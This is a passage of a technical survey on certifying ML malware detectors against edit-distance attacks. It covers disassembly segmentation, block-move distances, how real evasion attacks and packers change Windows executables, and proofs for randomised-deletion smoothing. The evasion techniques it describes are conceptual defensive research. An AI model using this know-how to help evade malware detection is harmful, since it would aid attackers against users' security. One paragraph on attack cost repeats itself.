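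*Probabilistic Disassembly*, by Miller, Kwon and colleagues, supports the same conclusion with a larger measurement, on 2,064 Linux programs. When disassembly started inside a genuine instruction, 99.992% of the resulting instruction sequences rejoined the genuine one within four instructions. This happens because the tail of an Intel instruction is often a valid instruction itself and ends at the same byte. After an insertion or deletion, the disassembler may likewise start reading the untouched bytes in the middle of an instruction.

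A radius of 128 blocks would guarantee a radius of 25 bytes if one byte edit never caused more than five block edits. The measurement doesn't establish that limit, because it describes what usually happens, and the attacker in the threat model can choose the worst position in the file.

No fixed L works for every possible file. In 32-bit code, each byte value from 184 to 191 starts a five-byte instruction that loads the next four bytes into a register. A file could contain a long stretch of only these eight values, in an irregular order. Wherever a disassembler starts, it will cut this stretch into blocks of five, so an inserted byte shifts every later cut, as it did with ABCDEFGHIJKL. A compiler is unlikely to produce such code, but a conversion that holds for all files has to allow for it.

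A defender could look for a limit that holds only near a particular file. But checking it by disassembling every file within the attacker's reach is feasible only for very small radii, as is classifying all those files.

Real programs also contain data among their instructions. A linear-sweep disassembler starts at the first byte of code and decodes one instruction after another. If it reaches data, it decodes that too and may run past the start of the next real instruction. A recursive disassembler follows the program's jumps and calls, so it can skip data but may miss code that it finds no route to. *XDA* (2020), a paper on disassembly by machine learning, notes that recovering the instructions perfectly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for all programs. In the worst case, the only difference between code and data is that the program can reach the code when it runs.

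*Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) describes a small patch near a padding instruction that misled several tools. Linear-sweep disassemblers lost their alignment and missed an instruction that the program would later execute. In Miller and colleagues' tests on Windows programs from a standard benchmark, the linear-sweep tool objdump missed 3,095 instructions because data was mixed with code.

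Such failures may be less common in ordinary software than these examples suggest. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries*, Andriesse, Chen and colleagues tested nine disassemblers on 981 compiled programs. They concluded that earlier research had exaggerated how often data sits among instructions and how often instructions overlap, because it concentrated on isolated difficult cases.

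Malware authors, however, may make their code hard to disassemble. When Linn and Debray altered programs to do this, linear sweep got about 15% to 42% of the instructions wrong, depending on how much they changed the code. An estimate of L from ordinary programs may therefore be too low for the files a malware detector has to classify. Better disassembly would help, but *Analyzing Bytes* (Priyadarshan, Jiang and Sekar, 2026) still describes it as a major challenge for complex instruction sets with variable-length instructions, such as Intel's x86.

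### Cutting an edited file again

The conversion above starts with an attacker who edits bytes. An attacker who edits whole instructions raises a separate problem, because the file the detector receives does not mark where the attacker's blocks begin and end.

Let g be a classifier that works on block sequences, so the complete detector computes f(x) = g(seg(x)). A block-level certificate of radius R guarantees that

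g(b′) = g(seg(x))

for every block sequence b′ within R edits of seg(x). The attacker makes such a b′ and joins its blocks into a file x′. The detector then cuts x′ itself and computes g(seg(x′)). For the certificate to apply to every such file, we need

seg(x′) = b′,

so that the detector recovers the blocks the attacker put in. If it finds different blocks, the guarantee still holds if their sequence happens to lie within R edits of seg(x), but nothing ensures that it does.

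Text cut at spaces meets this requirement. As long as no word contains a space, a sequence of words joined by spaces always splits back into the same words. Blocks of four symbols do not. Replacing ABCD with the shorter block ABC is one edit and gives ABC | EFGH | IJKL, but the detector would cut the joined sequence as

ABCE | FGHI | JKL,

which is three block edits from the original.

With linear sweep, whole instructions mostly behave like words. A disassembler that starts at the correct byte can determine where an instruction ends from that instruction's own bytes, so it also finds the correct start of the next one. But if the attacker adds a block containing only part of an instruction, the disassembler completes it with the bytes that follow.

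With a recursive disassembler such as Ghidra, editing one whole instruction can change how distant code is divided into blocks. Suppose a function has 200 four-byte instructions, and the disassembler finds it only through one call elsewhere in the program. If an attacker replaces that call, the disassembler may no longer recognise the function as code. Its 800 bytes would then count as 800 single elements instead of 200 blocks. The distance between the original and edited block sequences could be about 800, even though the attacker edited only one block. Disassemblers also find functions in other ways, so this will not happen every time.

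When Huang and colleagues introduce blocks, they apply the byte-level certificate to a sequence of blocks and state no condition on how the detector divides an edited file into blocks. Their guarantee is correct for every file whose new block sequence lies within the certified radius. However, an attacker who keeps the number of changed instructions within that radius might still produce a file whose block sequence falls outside it.

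A conversion in the opposite direction avoids the problem. If no block has more than M tokens, inserting, deleting or replacing one changes at most M tokens. After k block edits, the joined file is within M · k token edits of the original, however a disassembler would now split it. A byte-level certificate of radius r therefore covers any ⌊r/M⌋ instruction edits. With r = 128 and M = 15, that is only 8 instructions, but the guarantee requires no assumption about the disassembler.

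### Overwritten regions, inserted runs and moved blocks

"Block edit" can also refer to other attackers, whose changes a block radius does not measure.

One kind of attacker overwrites a single contiguous region of a file with any content of the same length. The region can begin anywhere, so it need not line up with instructions, but its width is usually limited. Researchers have certified malware detectors against this attacker.

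Some attackers can insert a run of tokens of any length as a single edit. *Edit Distance with Block Deletions* describes a related idea that biologists use to compare genetic sequences, the affine gap penalty. The penalty for a gap of k elements is a + b · k, where a is a fixed amount for opening the gap and b is a smaller amount for each element in it, so a long gap is treated as mostly one event.

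Counting a run of any length as one edit makes the threat model too permissive if the attacker can both insert and delete runs. The attacker could delete the whole file with one edit and insert any other file with a second. Only a classifier that makes the same prediction for every file could then have a certificate of radius 2.

The third attacker can move or copy a run of tokens to another place in the file in a single operation. Levenshtein distance has no such operation, so a move counts as deleting every token in the run and inserting it again elsewhere.

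The next table compares the distances these definitions assign to two block moves in ABCDEFGHIJKL. In one, the attacker moves ABCD to the end, and in the other, only AB.

| Way of counting | Moving ABCD | Moving AB |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance | 12 | 12 |
| Levenshtein distance | 8 | 4 |
| Edits to fixed blocks of four symbols | 2 | 3 |
| Overwritten region | one region, 12 symbols wide | one region, 12 symbols wide |
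| Runs inserted or deleted at unit cost | 2 | 2 |
| Block moves | 1 | 1 |

With fixed blocks, moving ABCD takes one deletion and one insertion, because ABCD is exactly one block. Moving AB shifts the boundaries and changes all three blocks, so the shorter move needs more block edits.

When a program is split into blocks of one instruction each, a moved routine usually spans many blocks. Moving 1,000 instructions past another 1,000 can require 2,000 block edits, although the attacker has made only one move.

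If a run of ℓ elements moves past g others, we can delete and reinsert either the run or the elements it passed, so the Levenshtein distance is at most 2 · min(ℓ, g). A certificate with a radius of 128 covers any single move in which the shorter of the two stretches has at most 64 elements. If the elements are instructions, the detector must also recover the same blocks after the move.

### Computing a distance with block moves

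The original work on block moves, Tichy's *The String-to-String Correction Problem with Block Moves* (1983), compares versions of a file so that a new version can be stored as a short list of instructions for building it from the old one. A longest common subsequence can miss useful matches because it has to keep the shared symbols in their original order. For "abcde" and "deabc", it finds "abc" but misses the shared "de".

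Tichy defines a block move as a triple (p, q, l), where the l symbols starting at position p in the old string also appear starting at position q in the new one. The task is to find the fewest triples that cover, exactly once, each symbol of the new string that also occurs in the old one. Two triples can use the same part of the old string, so they work more like copies than moves. For example, if the old string is "abc", covering "abcabc" takes two triples, each copying the whole old string.

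A simple algorithm finds the smallest set. It starts at the left end of the new string and takes the longest piece from there that occurs anywhere in the old string. It then repeats this from the end of that piece, skipping any symbol that doesn't occur in the old string. If the old string is "uvwuvwxy" and the new string is "zuvwxwu", it skips "z", takes "uvwx" and then takes "wu". Taking the longest piece is safe because a shorter one would leave more of the new string to cover. The basic version takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths, and Tichy (1984), the journal version of the report, includes one that takes time proportional to the size of the input.

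This count can't directly replace an edit distance, since even an unchanged file needs one triple. Each copy of a routine also needs at most one triple, so a file containing a thousand copies is at most a thousand triples away from a file with only one. In Tichy's tests on 1,400 pairs of successive file versions, almost all of them program text, the lists were only slightly shorter than those based on longest common subsequences, because moved and repeated lines were too rare to save much space.

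The problem becomes much harder when the attacker can use each piece only once. Lopresti and Tomkins studied several versions of it in *Block edit models for approximate string matching* (1997). According to *Pairwise sequence alignment with block and character edit operations* (2023), they looked for the set of matching blocks with the lowest total distance, and the versions differ in whether blocks may overlap and whether they must cover the whole string. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the blocks taken from one of the strings may overlap and need not cover it. Gańczorz and colleagues credit Lopresti and Tomkins with showing that edit distance with block moves is NP-hard, with or without block deletions, which means that no known algorithm computes it in polynomial time.

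Shapira and Storer, in *Edit Distance with Move Operations*, count three operations as one edit each: inserting a character, deleting a character and moving a substring of any length. Turning "cdeab" into "abcde" takes one move, while the Levenshtein distance is 4. They proved that deciding whether one string can become another within a given number of operations is NP-complete.

Their proof turns a packing problem into a pair of strings. Suppose we have items of sizes 2, 3, 1 and 4 and want to fill two bins of size 5 exactly. We write each item as a run of a's after a # sign, with two $ signs at the front to mark the bins:

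$$#aa#aaa#a#aaaa

The target string has the bins already full:

aaaaa$aaaaa$####

Four moves are enough, one for each item, with 2 and 3 going into one bin and 1 and 4 into the other. If the items did not fit, at least one run would have to be split, and four operations would not be enough. An algorithm that always found the minimum number of operations quickly could therefore also solve every packing problem of this type quickly.

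Part of the difficulty is that moves can build on each other. An attacker may assemble a piece from different parts of the file and then move it as a unit, which Shapira and Storer call a recursive move. In one of their examples, recursive moves reduce the number of operations from 6 to 4. They proved that avoiding recursive moves at most triples the number of operations, and *Edit Distance with Block Deletions* shows that this factor can't be improved. The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deletions of whole runs when block moves are not allowed, so the hardness comes from the moves.

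Shapira and Storer proposed an approximation that repeatedly replaces the longest substring shared by both strings with a new symbol, then computes an ordinary edit distance. They reported that the result was within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. According to *Edit Distance with Block Deletions*, this guarantee holds only for some strings, and on others the error can grow roughly with the square root of the length. Gańczorz and colleagues used the locally consistent cuts described earlier to obtain a logarithmic factor for all strings, in time proportional to their length.

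A certificate against block moves may still be possible even though the distance is hard to compute, because it only has to show that the prediction stays the same throughout a set of files, without finding the exact distance to each one. The set is fairly small for a single move, which swaps two neighbouring stretches of a file. Three cut points determine the result, so a 10,240-byte file has at most about 1.8 × 10¹¹ such rearrangements. At a thousand files a second per machine, classifying all of them would take nearly six years on one machine, or about two days on a thousand machines.

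## Does edit distance describe what malware authors do?

Malware authors may not care how much a file changes, so a threat model that limits the number of edits has to justify the limit. Huang and colleagues give their reasons in several places in *RS-Del*. Put together, they form an argument with five premises:

1. Attackers change the length of files, so a model that allows only substitutions misses some of what they do.
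2. Insertions, deletions and substitutions of bytes can express every change to a file.
3. Many attacks make small changes repeatedly, so the edit distance grows with the attacker's effort.
4. These changes act on instructions, header fields or sections, so blocks are the natural unit.
5. The edit ball also contains broken and harmless files, but this only makes a certificate stronger than it needs to be.

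The third premise carries the most weight. Without it, there is little reason to expect an attacker to stay inside the ball.

### Attackers change the length of files

Some attacks on malware detectors overwrite bytes in place, and others add content. Huang and colleagues cite two attacks that add content as a reason to go beyond Hamming distance. One moves code into a new section, a contiguous stretch of the file that holds code or data. The other adds sections copied from harmless programs. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes two more, which insert between 512 and 4,096 bytes early in the file.

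However, these examples do little to justify a small edit-distance radius. The two attacks that Huang and colleagues cite change about 17,000 and two million bytes in a typical file, but the radius they emphasise is 128 bytes. In their tests, the attacks that typically fit within that radius only overwrite header bytes, and a Hamming certificate also covers such overwrites.

The Windows file format also makes small insertions awkward. Each section must start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, called the file alignment, and filler takes up any space left before the next section. The same insertion in *Adversarial EXEmples* therefore took 512 bytes in some files and 4,096 in others.

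Insertions matter even when the attacked file is exactly as long as the original, because an attacker can still make a short insertion if there is enough filler to remove. Suppose an attacker inserts a three-byte instruction at the start of a 20,000-byte code section and removes three filler bytes from the end. The Levenshtein distance is at most 6, plus any bytes changed to correct jumps and addresses that the shift has made wrong, but the Hamming distance could be close to 20,000.

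Deletions seem to be the least useful of the three operations to malware authors. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically. Removing the library functions that a program imports requires its source code, which someone who buys ready-made malware may not have. But leaving deletions out of the threat model would gain nothing in Huang and colleagues' method, where the same formula gives the certified radius whether the attacker can only substitute or can also insert and delete.

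### Any change can be written as byte edits

Evasion attacks differ widely in what they do to a program, but Huang and colleagues observe that byte edits can express all of them. This is true, but it is equally true of any two files. An attacker can always overwrite as many bytes as the shorter file has and then insert or delete the rest, so

dist_Lev(x, x′) ≤ max(|x|, |x′|).

A 250,000-byte piece of malware can be turned into a 200,000-byte text editor with at most 250,000 edits. Edit distance therefore doesn't rule out any change to a file until the threat model limits the number of edits.

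Edit distance provides a common unit for measuring attacks. The defender doesn't have to list the possible attacks in advance, because an unpublished technique also falls inside the edit-distance ball if it changes few enough bytes.

To put a budget of 128 bytes in perspective, Huang and colleagues examined YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for patterns written by analysts. They ran a rule set from Nextron Systems on a sample of programs from VTFeed, a dataset collected in 2020 from the file-scanning service VirusTotal. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so they conclude that an attacker could evade most rules by editing fewer than that.

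The measurement shows that 128 edits is a substantial budget against this kind of detector. It may overstate the number of edits required, since an exact pattern stops matching as soon as one of its bytes changes. But the 83% is a share of matches, not files, and a file that triggers ten rules evades detection only if all ten stop matching. The attacker may also be unable to change the relevant bytes without breaking the program.

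The result is hard to transfer to neural networks. Analysts write YARA rules to recognise short, distinctive patterns, whereas a network such as MalConv combines responses from many parts of a file. Evading it could take fewer edits or many more. Even if 128 edits are usually enough to evade YARA, an attacker who faces a stronger detector has no reason to stop at 128.

### When two programs do the same thing

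Huang and colleagues require the attacked file to be functionally equivalent to the original, meaning that it still does what the original did. This requirement is hard to define precisely.

Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, a paper on malware detection with language models, uses execution traces. A trace records the observable effects of one run of a program, such as writes to memory and calls to the operating system. Let Tr(P) be the set of traces that program P can produce, and let T be the attacker's transformation. Then T is valid if

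for every τ in Tr(P), there is a τ′ in Tr(T(P)) with τ ≈ τ′,

where ≈ means that both runs have the same sequence of effects.

Karbab calls this observational equivalence, but the condition applies in only one direction. The altered program must reproduce every run of the original, but it may also have runs that the original never had. This suits a malware author, who needs the harmful behaviour to survive and may not mind if the program does other things. Full equivalence would also require the condition to hold with P and T(P) exchanged. The formula also doesn't include inputs, so the matching run could occur on a different input.

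One of Karbab's examples pairs a loop of six instructions with an equivalent loop of seven. The longer loop uses a different register, increases its counter with a different instruction and begins with an instruction that does nothing. The table gives the bytes of both loops in the usual 32-bit encoding.

| Original instruction | Altered instruction | Byte edits |
|---|---|---|
| – | 144 | 1 |
| 139 69 252 | 139 93 252 | 1 |
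| 131 240 90 | 131 243 90 | 1 |
| 137 69 252 | 137 93 252 | 1 |
| 65 | 131 193 1 | 3 |
| 131 249 100 | 131 249 100 | 0 |
| 124 241 | 124 238 | 1 |

The distance is 8 in bytes and 6 in instructions. The last instruction jumps back to the start of the loop, and its second byte, which gives the length of the jump, has to change because the loop is now three bytes longer. At least eight byte edits are needed because five of the original bytes (69 twice, 240, 65 and 241) don't occur in the altered loop, so each needs a substitution or a deletion, and the extra length needs at least three insertions.

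An attacker can make such changes as often as they like. Karbab notes that the distance between the features of two programs can grow arbitrarily large while their behaviour stays the same. Edit distance can grow in the same way, since inserting a thousand instructions that do nothing adds at least a thousand bytes. The set of equivalent programs therefore extends beyond any edit ball.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore count two programs as equivalent if they behave the same way in every one of a set of automated tests. An attacker can check this condition, but programs that meet it may still differ on an input that nobody tried.

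### Distance as a proxy for cost

*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, describes an attack on a real file as a modification that misleads the detector at minimal cost. Edit distance is one possible measure of that cost. Others are the attacker's time, the number of queries to the detector and the risk of attracting attention.

Edit distance is one possible measure of the burden an attack places on the attacker. Others are time, the number of queries to the detector and the risk of attracting attention.

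Huang and colleagues have in mind attacks that repeatedly make a small local change and check the result. They write that edit distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of iterations in these attacks, so the attacker has an incentive to keep the distance small. We can make part of this exact. If each iteration changes at most c bytes, then by the triangle inequality, t iterations produce a file at most c · t edits from the original. With a certificate of radius r, a successful attack therefore needs more than r/c iterations.

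With r = 128 and c = 4, leaving the ball takes at least 33 iterations. But in the white-box tests in *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio and colleagues allowed 256 bytes to be adjusted per iteration, so with c = 256 a single iteration could leave the ball.

Iterations can take a lot of resources when a change might break the program, because the attacker has to run each new version in an isolated environment. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, explain that this means restoring the environment to its uninfected state every time. Attacks that only add content the program never executes avoid these steps.

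Huang and colleagues measured the Levenshtein distance of five published attacks on 500 attacked files. The table's last column is an assessment based on how each attack works.

| What the attack alters | Median distance | Does distance track effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Header fields, such as section names and the checksum | 17 bytes | Partly: the distance is small, but the available fields limit it |
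| Unused bytes in the DOS header | 58 bytes | Partly: the distance is small, but the available space limits it |
| Code, which it displaces to a new section | 17.2 KB | Yes: each displaced piece adds to the distance |
| Slack space, meaning bytes the program doesn't use | 34.7 KB | Weakly: one calculation can change many bytes |
| The end of the file, where it appends sections from harmless programs | 2.10 MB | No: large additions are cheap |

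Code displacement fits the premise best. The attack moves code one piece at a time, and each piece counts roughly twice toward the edit distance, once where other instructions replace it and once at its new location.

The two header attacks stay close to the original file because they can change only a few bytes. The DOS-header attack can overwrite 58 bytes, and its median distance is 58. The black-box version in *Adversarial EXEmples* starts its search with random values in all the editable bytes, so the distance is near its maximum from the first iteration. These attacks show that a small edit-distance budget covers some real techniques, but they don't show that distance grows with the attacker's effort.

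For appended sections, the relationship can even run the other way. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues have the attacker minimise

f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s),

where x ⊕ s is the malware with the added content s, f is the detector's malware score and C(s) is the number of added bytes. The weight λ determines how much the attacker cares about size. A separate limit applies to the number of queries. The researchers include the size penalty because a file with an unusual size or number of sections is easy to notice.

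They report that adding enough harmless content typically produces a version that evades detection. If the detector reveals only its final label, their algorithm first finds such a version and then uses further queries to shrink it, so reducing the edit distance takes extra work.

Huang and colleagues allowed every attack up to 200 iterations, yet the largest median edit distance among the attacks is more than 100,000 times the smallest. Edit distance may be a reasonable measure of effort within one attack, but it is a poor way to compare different attacks. The researchers say that attacks with millions of edits arguably fall outside their threat model, which they describe as a step towards more realistic ones.

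Gimenez and colleagues consider guarantees against small changes unrealistic for malware and prefer to limit which transformations the attacker can make. Their reason is that an altered image has to look right to a person, but the victim of malware never looks at the file's bytes, so a larger change makes the malware no less useful.

This is a strong objection to treating a certified radius as a measure of security against all malware authors, but small edits still matter. Gimenez and colleagues describe the attacks in their experiments as very effective even with minimal modifications. A detector that fails after 17 edits is easy to evade, whether or not attackers are willing to make two million. A robust detector must therefore resist small edits, but that alone doesn't make it robust.

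### Changing a program and changing its features

Many detectors use features computed from a program, such as the functions it imports, instead of its raw bytes. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish the problem space, which contains actual programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that the model receives. A feature mapping φ takes each program z to its features x = φ(z).

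An attacker may calculate that a change δ to the features would mislead the model, but still has to find a working program with those features. Such a program may not exist. Adding a function call, for instance, may also require parameters and supporting code, which change other features. If T is the attacker's transformation of the program, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for these side effects. They can help or hinder the attack, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

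Edit distance avoids part of this problem because it applies to the file itself. Every altered program is a byte sequence, so a certificate for all byte sequences within r edits covers every program in that range. Side effects still add to the number of edits. Appending a section requires changes to the header, and lengthening Karbab's loop changed the length of its jump.

Pierazzi and colleagues also tested whether the size of a change in feature space reflects the attacker's effort. Using apps from a collection of about 170,000, they attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version designed to make attackers change more features. The attack succeeded for every malicious app that the detectors had originally detected, excluding apps that caused errors in the modification software.

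Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but the altered apps had similar overall statistics, such as size, whichever detector they were meant to evade. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to modify, and none took more than 2,000. The researchers conclude that measuring effort by the size of the feature change overestimates the robustness of the defence.

Their experiment concerned features rather than bytes, so it doesn't directly refute edit distance as a measure of the attacker's effort. But the explanation probably applies to bytes too. Once software makes the changes automatically, doubling the number of changes doesn't necessarily double the attacker's work.

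### Packing makes large edits cheap

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*, write that packing hides a program's original contents from antivirus software with little effort. Unless the file is run, only the unpacking routine and the encoded data are visible. Packing changes most of the original bytes, so the edit distance can approach the size of the file.

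Attackers can rent a packer instead of writing one. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes operators who sell access by subscription or per use. Li and colleagues give the example of TrickGate, a packing service that kept changing and evaded detection for more than six years. A customer of such a service has no obvious reason to care whether the packer changes 10,000 bytes or a million.

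Large edits such as packing do not necessarily fool a classifier. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) measured the correlation between each malware family's rate of off-the-shelf packing and how accurately models classified that family from static features. It was 0.015 for telling malware from harmless software and 0.0001 for identifying the family, and neither was statistically significant. The paper cautions that newer protection tools could target static models specifically.

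Packing can make a program look suspicious. According to *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), training datasets contain many more packed files among malware than among harmless programs, so models learn to associate packing with malware. *PackHero* (2025) notes that this can lead a detector to flag every packed program. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscation in their attack because antivirus companies often treat it as a sign of malware.

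Attackers can respond by making packed files less conspicuous. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than 30% of malware samples used encoding tricks to make their data look less random. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the claim that large edits are easy to make, but not that they always work.

Edit distance also doesn't measure the risk of attracting attention. A detector doesn't have the original version of a packed file, so the file looks suspicious only because of its present contents. A file that is 300,000 edits from its original may look ordinary.

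### Instructions, header fields and sections

Huang and colleagues expect attackers to edit meaningful objects, such as whole instructions, more often than arbitrary bytes. This is plausible, but the five attacks don't all edit the same kind of object. The displacement attack works mainly on instructions, while the other four change header fields, unused bytes or whole sections.

The larger attacks also fall outside a radius of 128 when edits are counted in instructions. An instruction is at most 15 bytes long, so the median displacement attack, at 17.2 KB, would need more than 1,100 block edits, about nine times that radius. By the same calculation, the slack-space attack would need more than 2,300 and the appended sections about 140,000. Counting in instructions does not reduce the number of edits in the header attacks, because Huang and colleagues' segmentation leaves each header byte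 as a separate element.

If each section were one block, appending ten sections would take only ten edits, plus a few for the header, but a single edit could also replace all of the program's code.

Packed files raise a further difficulty because their instructions are hard to identify. Li and colleagues report that IDA Pro, a leading commercial disassembler, misidentified 109 instructions in programs packed with the packer PECompact. They also tested superset disassembly, which considers many possible starting points for instructions. Its false positive rate averaged 99.5% on programs packed with ZProtect. The encoded data contains no genuine instructions until the program unpacks it, so any blocks a disassembler finds there are unrelated to what the attacker changed.

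The premise that edit distance describes what malware authors do is most convincing for ordinary, unpacked code. Replacing a six-byte instruction in such code is one decision by the attacker, so it makes sense to count it as one edit.

### Broken and harmless files inside the ball

Windows won't run a program if the two-byte signature at the beginning of the file is wrong, so even an edit ball of radius 1 contains files that don't run.

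Let E(x) be the set of files that are functionally equivalent to x. An attacker with r edits can make use only of the files in

B_r(x) ∩ E(x).

A certificate for the whole edit distance ball also covers the functionally equivalent files within it, so including broken files doesn't weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues consider it necessary to include them because functionally equivalent files are difficult to specify, let alone analyse.

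However, including files that don't run can make the certified radius much smaller. Suppose the nearest misclassified file is 30 edits away but won't run, while the nearest one that works is 900 edits away. A correct certificate that covers every file within its radius can then have a radius of at most 29, although the attacker needs 900 edits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates may underestimate robustness to real attacks, which have to keep the program working.

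Harmless files within the certified edit distance of malware cause a different problem, because the certificate requires the detector to classify them as malicious too. This may be acceptable for a disabled copy of the malware. It is less acceptable for a legitimate program when the malware is a copy of that program with a small amount of malicious code added. Pierazzi and colleagues say their method could readily transplant malicious code into a harmless app, given data that marks which code is malicious.

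Let x be the malicious version, with certified radius r, and y the legitimate program, with certified radius s. If the detector classifies both correctly, then

r + s < dist_Lev(x, y).

The certified radii of a malicious program and a benign one must add up to less than the edit distance between them. Otherwise, some file on a shortest path between them would fall within both radii, and the detector would have to classify it as both malicious and benign. If the two programs are 200 edits apart, they can't both have a certified radius of 100, however good the detector is.

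## Proving that a prediction survives every small edit

Huang and colleagues obtain their certificates by randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. Their version, RS-Del (randomised deletion), alters the copies only by deleting elements. If each copy keeps only a small part of the input, most copies contain few or none of the attacker's edits, so a small number of edits can change only some of the votes. The certificates cover substitutions and insertions as well as deletions.

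### Deleting and voting

Let h be the base model, such as MalConv, and let p be the deletion rate. RS-Del classifies and certifies a file x in six steps:

1. Copy x, deleting each element independently with probability p. The remaining elements close up and keep their order.
2. Classify the shortened copy with h.
3. Do this for 1,000 copies and predict the class that wins the vote.
4. Make 4,000 new copies, classify them and count the votes for the predicted class.
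5. From that count, compute a lower bound on the class's true vote share that holds with 95% confidence.
6. Convert the bound into a certified radius, or abstain if the bound is below the share of votes that the class needs.

The numbers are the default settings in the researchers' certification experiments. The true vote share is

μ(x) = Pr[h(z) = y],

where z is a random shortened copy of x and y is the predicted class. Computing it exactly would mean considering every possible set of deletions, and a file of n elements has 2ⁿ of them. Step 4 needs new copies because the first 1,000 have already determined which class to test.

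Sampling makes the radius slightly smaller. If 3,600 of the 4,000 copies are assigned the predicted class, the observed vote share is 0.9, but the lower bound is about 0.892. A unanimous vote gives a bound of about 0.9993. The 95% confidence level applies to this bound and does not mean that 5% of attacks succeed. If the bound is correct, no attack within the radius can push the true vote share below the threshold. However, a detector that estimates an attacked file's share from 1,000 copies can still make a sampling error when the share is close to the threshold.

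With p = 0.995, a file of a million bytes shrinks to about 5,000 bytes per copy. A thousand copies together still include more than 99% of the file's bytes. Ordinary models perform poorly on such fragments, so Huang and colleagues train the base model on shortened files. The proof makes no assumption about how h works and uses only its answers. The certificates therefore remain valid even if the base model is poorly trained, although poor training leads to wrong predictions and small radii. The method does not suit detectors that run the program, because a program with most of its bytes missing generally will not run.

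### Why substitutions can change only some votes

Suppose an attacker substitutes r elements of x to produce a file x′ of the same length. We delete the same randomly chosen positions from both files. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all r changed positions. The shortened files are then identical, so h must classify them the same way.

In the remaining cases the copies may differ. The proof assumes the worst, which is that every such copy of x votes for y and every such copy of x′ votes against it. These cases have probability 1 − p^r, so

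μ(x′) ≥ μ(x) − (1 − p^r).

Let ν be the share of votes that class y needs, which is one half in an ordinary two-class vote. The prediction is safe as long as μ − 1 + p^r ≥ ν, where μ is the share for the clean file. Solving for r gives the certified radius

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋.

For p = 0.995, μ = 0.9 and ν = 0.5, the radius is 101. After 101 substitutions, the vote share is at least 0.503. After 102, the bound drops to 0.4997, so the proof no longer guarantees the prediction.

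Each changed element survives with probability 0.005, so at 101 edits a copy contains about half a changed element on average. The average at the radius is roughly the same for other deletion rates. Raising the deletion rate p to 0.999 increases the radius to 510 but leaves the base model only a fifth as many bytes in each copy. The radius depends on the vote share and the deletion rate, and file length matters only through its effect on the vote. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate vary with the input.

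No tighter formula is possible without more information about the file or the base model. Suppose r bytes of x share a value that occurs nowhere else in the file, and the attacker replaces them all with another value that does not occur in it. A base model could classify every copy containing the old value as malicious and every copy containing the new value as benign. The vote share then falls by exactly 1 − p^r.

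### The proof for all three operations

Insertions and deletions change the length of the file, so we can no longer match x and x′ position by position. The proof instead uses a longest common subsequence w of the two files. Let a and b be the numbers of elements outside w in x and x′, respectively.

With probability p^a, random deletion removes all a extra elements from x. Because it treats every element independently, the rest of the copy then has exactly the same distribution as a shortened copy of w. All other copies of x might vote for y, so

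μ(x) ≤ p^a · μ(w) + 1 − p^a.

Random deletion likewise removes all b extra elements from x′ with probability p^b. This time the other copies might all vote against y, so

μ(x′) ≥ p^b · μ(w).

Combining the two inequalities eliminates the unknown share μ(w):

μ(x′) ≥ p^(b − a) · (μ(x) − 1 + p^a).

Huang and colleagues reach the same bound by pairing deletions. Every way of reducing x to some part of w is paired with one that reduces x′ to the same part. The probabilities of the two always differ by a factor of p^(b − a), and h gives the same output for both because the resulting copies are identical.

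"Align" and "assign" share the subsequence "aign", so a is 1 (the l) and b is 2 (the two s's). If p = 0.9 and the classifier puts 90% of the shortened copies of "align" in a class, then it puts at least 0.9 × (0.9 − 1 + 0.9) = 72% of the shortened copies of "assign" in the same class.

Deletion alone is enough because, whatever mixture of edits the attacker makes, the original and edited files still have a common subsequence, and deletion can reduce both to it. Smoothing only has to make the copies of similar files statistically similar, so it doesn't have to imitate the attacker. Deletion also shortens the copies, so they take less computation to classify, whereas random insertions would lengthen them.

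### From common subsequences to edit counts

A certificate has to hold for every attacked file within r edits, so the next step expresses the bound in numbers of edits. Suppose the attacker makes s substitutions, i insertions and d deletions. The elements of x that the attacker leaves alone form a common subsequence of the two files, so

a ≤ s + d,

and the change in length gives b − a = i − d. Therefore

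μ(x′) ≥ p^(i − d) · (μ(x) − 1 + p^(s + d)).

Huang and colleagues' version of this step uses an equation where only an inequality holds. They state that the longest-common-subsequence distance equals the number of insertions, plus the number of deletions, plus twice the number of substitutions. The strings "ab" and "ba" are a counterexample. Turning one into the other takes a minimum of two edits, and two substitutions are enough, so the equation gives a distance of 4. But their longest common subsequence has length 1, so the true distance is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

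The certificate remains sound because the edit counts can only overestimate the distance, and a larger distance lowers the guaranteed vote share. The overestimate can make the guarantee weaker than necessary. For "ab" and "ba" with p = 0.9 and μ = 0.9, the subsequence itself guarantees a share of 0.8, while the formula with two substitutions guarantees only 0.71.

It remains to find the most harmful mixture of r edits. Multiplying out the bound gives

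p^(s + i) − (1 − μ) · p^(i − d).

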